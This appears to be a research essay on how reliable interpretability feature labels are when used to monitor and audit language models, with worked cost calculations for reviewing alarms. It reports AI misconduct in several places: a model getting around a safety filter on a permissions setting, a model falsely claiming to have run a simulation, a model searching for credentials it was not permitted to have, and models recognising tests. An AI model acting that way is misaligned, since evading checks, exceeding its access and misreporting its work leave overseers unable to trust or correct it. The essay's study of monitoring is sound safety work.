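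The methods became more routine during 2026. Anthropic tried SAE features as practical tools in its assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, and in the card for Claude Mythos Preview it describes using them to monitor training on a large scale. Researchers started from a list of concepts, such as deception and awareness of being tested, and an automated pipeline found a feature for each by contrasting pairs of texts. They flagged a transcript if a feature's peak activation was in the top 1% relative to a reference set. They discarded groups of transcripts in which the model had only read about the concept or written fiction about it, and people reviewed the most worrying of the rest. This filter checks the transcript for the most likely rival descriptions, so it works even if the label is ambiguous.

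In one case, a safety filter stopped the model from writing a dangerous permissions setting into a script, and the model planned to leave a gap where the user could add it. Features related to evasion, secrecy and policy violation fired, which could mean that the model represented its plan as wrong. But a second tool, which turns activations into sentences, described the workaround as legitimate. Anthropic concluded that the features tracked the act of getting around a check, not a belief that doing so was wrong. Anthropic warns that the second tool can invent details, so its description doesn't settle the question.

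The distinction matters because such readings have since appeared in system card summaries. In June 2026, Anthropic wrote that interpretability analyses indicate Claude Mythos 5 is aware that its reckless actions are transgressive. A feature that fires whenever a model breaks a rule would not be enough evidence for that statement.

More recent work relies less on fixed labels. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) introduces a tool that writes a new description of the activations at each token, on the grounds that SAEs and similar tools "don't speak for themselves". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that Anthropic gave this tool to a Claude-based investigator, which read transcripts that other monitoring had flagged. In one transcript, the model claimed to have run a simulation, and the tool's text included "never actually ran it in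 the session". The session had no means of running code, so the claim was false regardless of the tool's output. The tool's text also suggested that the model knew this, which is much harder to check, and a description of one token's activations can have rivals just as a feature's label can.

### An audit built on labels

SemanticLens, the labelling method of Dreyer and colleagues, bases the whole audit on labels. The auditor lists the concepts that a network should use for a decision and those it shouldn't. The method compares each neuron with both lists and estimates how much the neuron contributes to the decision. A person then inspects the important neurons that match neither list.

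For the class "ox" in an image classifier, the unwanted concepts included palm trees, carts and Indian people, who often appear in photographs of oxen at work. To check the network's behaviour, Dreyer and colleagues then generated pictures that combined all three concepts but contained no ox. "Ox" was among the network's top five predictions for more than half of them.

Such an audit could miss a second concept that activates a neuron. The paper describes neuron 179 in one layer as a detector of long-furred animals on grass. Elsewhere it lists neuron 179 as one of three neurons that matched no listed concept, and associates it with Indian people. One of the numbers may be a misprint. If not, the neuron has an acceptable label but also responds to a second concept, and an auditor who had listed "long fur" but not that concept might have approved the neuron.

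Labels were also a poor guide to which neurons to remove. In a network that detects melanoma, Dreyer and colleagues deleted 40 of the 512 neurons in one layer because their labels referred to irrelevant things such as rulers, plasters and reddened skin. After the deletion, adding a red tint to images without melanoma still reduced accuracy by over 20%. Retraining the network on images with such artefacts added at random worked much better. The labels had helped identify a real problem, but presumably other neurons carried the same information.

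### When the less likely label should decide

Suppose a monitor flags a transcript because a feature fired. Based on the evidence, there is a 70% chance that the feature means "stories about deceit" and a 30% chance that it means "the model's own deceit". Ignoring the flag causes 100 units of harm if the second meaning is right and none if the first is. A review takes effort equivalent to 5 units of harm, and we assume for simplicity that it always prevents the harm. All these numbers are invented.

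| Choice | Cost if "stories about deceit" | Cost if "the model's own deceit" | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the alarm | 0 | 100 | 0.3 × 100 = 30 |
| Review the transcript | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Review is the right choice even though the winning label is harmless. It remains right as long as the chance of the second meaning exceeds 5%. In general, an action that costs c and prevents a loss L with probability d is worth taking when

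p > c / (d × L)

where p is the probability of the dangerous meaning. If reviewers would catch only half of the real cases, the threshold rises to 10%. An action that costs 60, perhaps a delayed release, needs a probability above 60% even if it always works. At 30%, then, the alarm justifies a review but not the delay.

A vote share can't replace p, because resampling can't add inputs missing from the probing dataset. A dataset of web pages may contain many stories about deceit but no example of the model deceiving a user. If "stories about deceit" then won 97 of 100 resamples, someone might put the chance of the other meaning at 3%, calculate an expected loss of 3 and ignore the alarm without good reason.

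The feature may also respond to both real deceit and stories, in which case p should be the share of alarms that involve real deceit. Reviewing alarms measures that share directly. If 59 randomly chosen alarms are all about stories, the 95% upper limit on the share is just below 5%, and further reviews are hard to justify at these costs. The 59 reviews cost 295, about as much as missing three real cases. The result applies only to similar transcripts from the same version of the model.

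### "Labels are only leads"

Many researchers would object that nobody should base a safety decision on a label. A label suggests an experiment, and if the label is wrong, the experiment fails and the researcher loses an afternoon. Wang and colleagues describe their SAE this way, as a source of hypotheses to test with causal experiments. On this view, recording uncertainty in detail for each of 2 million features would take far more time than it saved.

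The objection holds for their main experiment. They chose features by activation and by effect, so a bad label could not have removed one from the study. It also holds for any feature that someone will test regardless of its label.

Experiments can't correct a wrong label if labels determine which features get tested. To study destructive actions by Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic steered the model with a set of candidates that included SAE features chosen because their interpretations seemed relevant. A relevant feature mislabelled "political argumentation" would have had little chance of being chosen, and if it was left out, no experiment would have revealed the mistake. Kim and colleagues note that explaining models can also write misleading labels, so a harmless label is not a safe reason to skip a feature.

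Choosing features without labels avoids this problem only when researchers know what misbehaviour they are looking for. Wang and colleagues ranked features using only the bad training data, without the prompts that reveal misalignment. The toxic persona feature and three sarcastic ones were still among the top 100. But without a known misbehaviour to measure, steering can't show which of the 100 matter, and a researcher would have to interpret each one to find out. Labels therefore matter most in the search for unknown misbehaviour, where experiments are least able to correct them.

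### Requirements for four uses

| Use of the label | Harm from a wrong label | Minimum requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Searching for leads | A relevant feature never gets tested | Search rival labels and promoted output tokens; test some features regardless of label |
| Monitoring | Missed cases, or too many false alarms | Measured alarm rates on transcripts like those to be monitored |
| Steering or removing a feature | An unexpected change, or no real change | Effects at several strengths, compared with random directions |
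| Evidence for a release | A false conclusion about the model | A conclusion that holds under every close rival label, or evidence that rules the rivals out |

Labels used as leads should have to meet only light requirements. Searching output tokens as well as labels takes little effort and would have found the "provocative" feature, whose tokens include "outrage", "screaming" and "evil". Researchers shouldn't choose features by how well their descriptions score, because the top-ranked features in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* changed almost completely when the scoring texts changed. A few experiments on features that changed a lot in training but have unremarkable labels would show how much the search is missing.

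When a label is used for monitoring, how often it raises correct and false alarms matters more than its name. Reviewers need to read some transcripts that raised no alarm, to find missed cases. They also need material in which the concept should be rare, to estimate false alarms. Anthropic included such material when it measured test awareness in Claude Mythos Preview, using the tool that turns activations into sentences. About 7.6% of the model's turns in staged audits showed awareness, including turns where the model mentioned it openly, compared with roughly 0.3% in ordinary coding sessions. A separate probe for the same concept agreed only weakly with the tool, so the probe's alarm rates would have to be measured separately.

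Steering needs stricter tests because even a correct label can suggest the wrong effect. Claude Mythos Preview had a feature labelled "unsafe and risky code", which was active while the model searched for login credentials it wasn't supposed to have. Amplifying the feature often made the model stop and refuse to continue, though the label might suggest that it would make the search worse. Suppressing the feature also ended the search, but the model then did the task by ordinary means. In some other settings, moderate amplification increased misconduct and stronger amplification reduced it, so a test's conclusion could depend on the strength used. Anthropic also found that features' effects often changed during later training, so the test has to use the version of the model that the company will deploy. When researchers remove a feature, they must check the behaviour afterwards as well as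 the feature, as the melanoma network shows.

For a release decision, reviewers can do a simple check by restating the conclusion with the rival label. The claim that suppressing this feature makes Claude Sonnet 4.5 behave worse holds under either description of the feature. The claim that the model behaves well partly because it recognises tests depends on which label is right, so it also needs the comparison with real fraud. The model version matters too, because the internal readings in the card for Claude Mythos 5.1 all come from an early snapshot.

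A claim that no dangerous feature exists also needs an estimate of the chance that the search would have found one. Suppose an auditor initially thinks there is a 20% chance that a model has such a feature. Finding nothing lowers that to about 2% if the search would detect the feature 90% of the time, but only to 17% if it would detect it 20% of the time. Auditors can roughly estimate the detection rate by testing the search on features with known effects. For example, searching the published descriptions for "toxic", "unethical" or "deception" would return two of the ten features that Wang and colleagues found to control misalignment most strongly.
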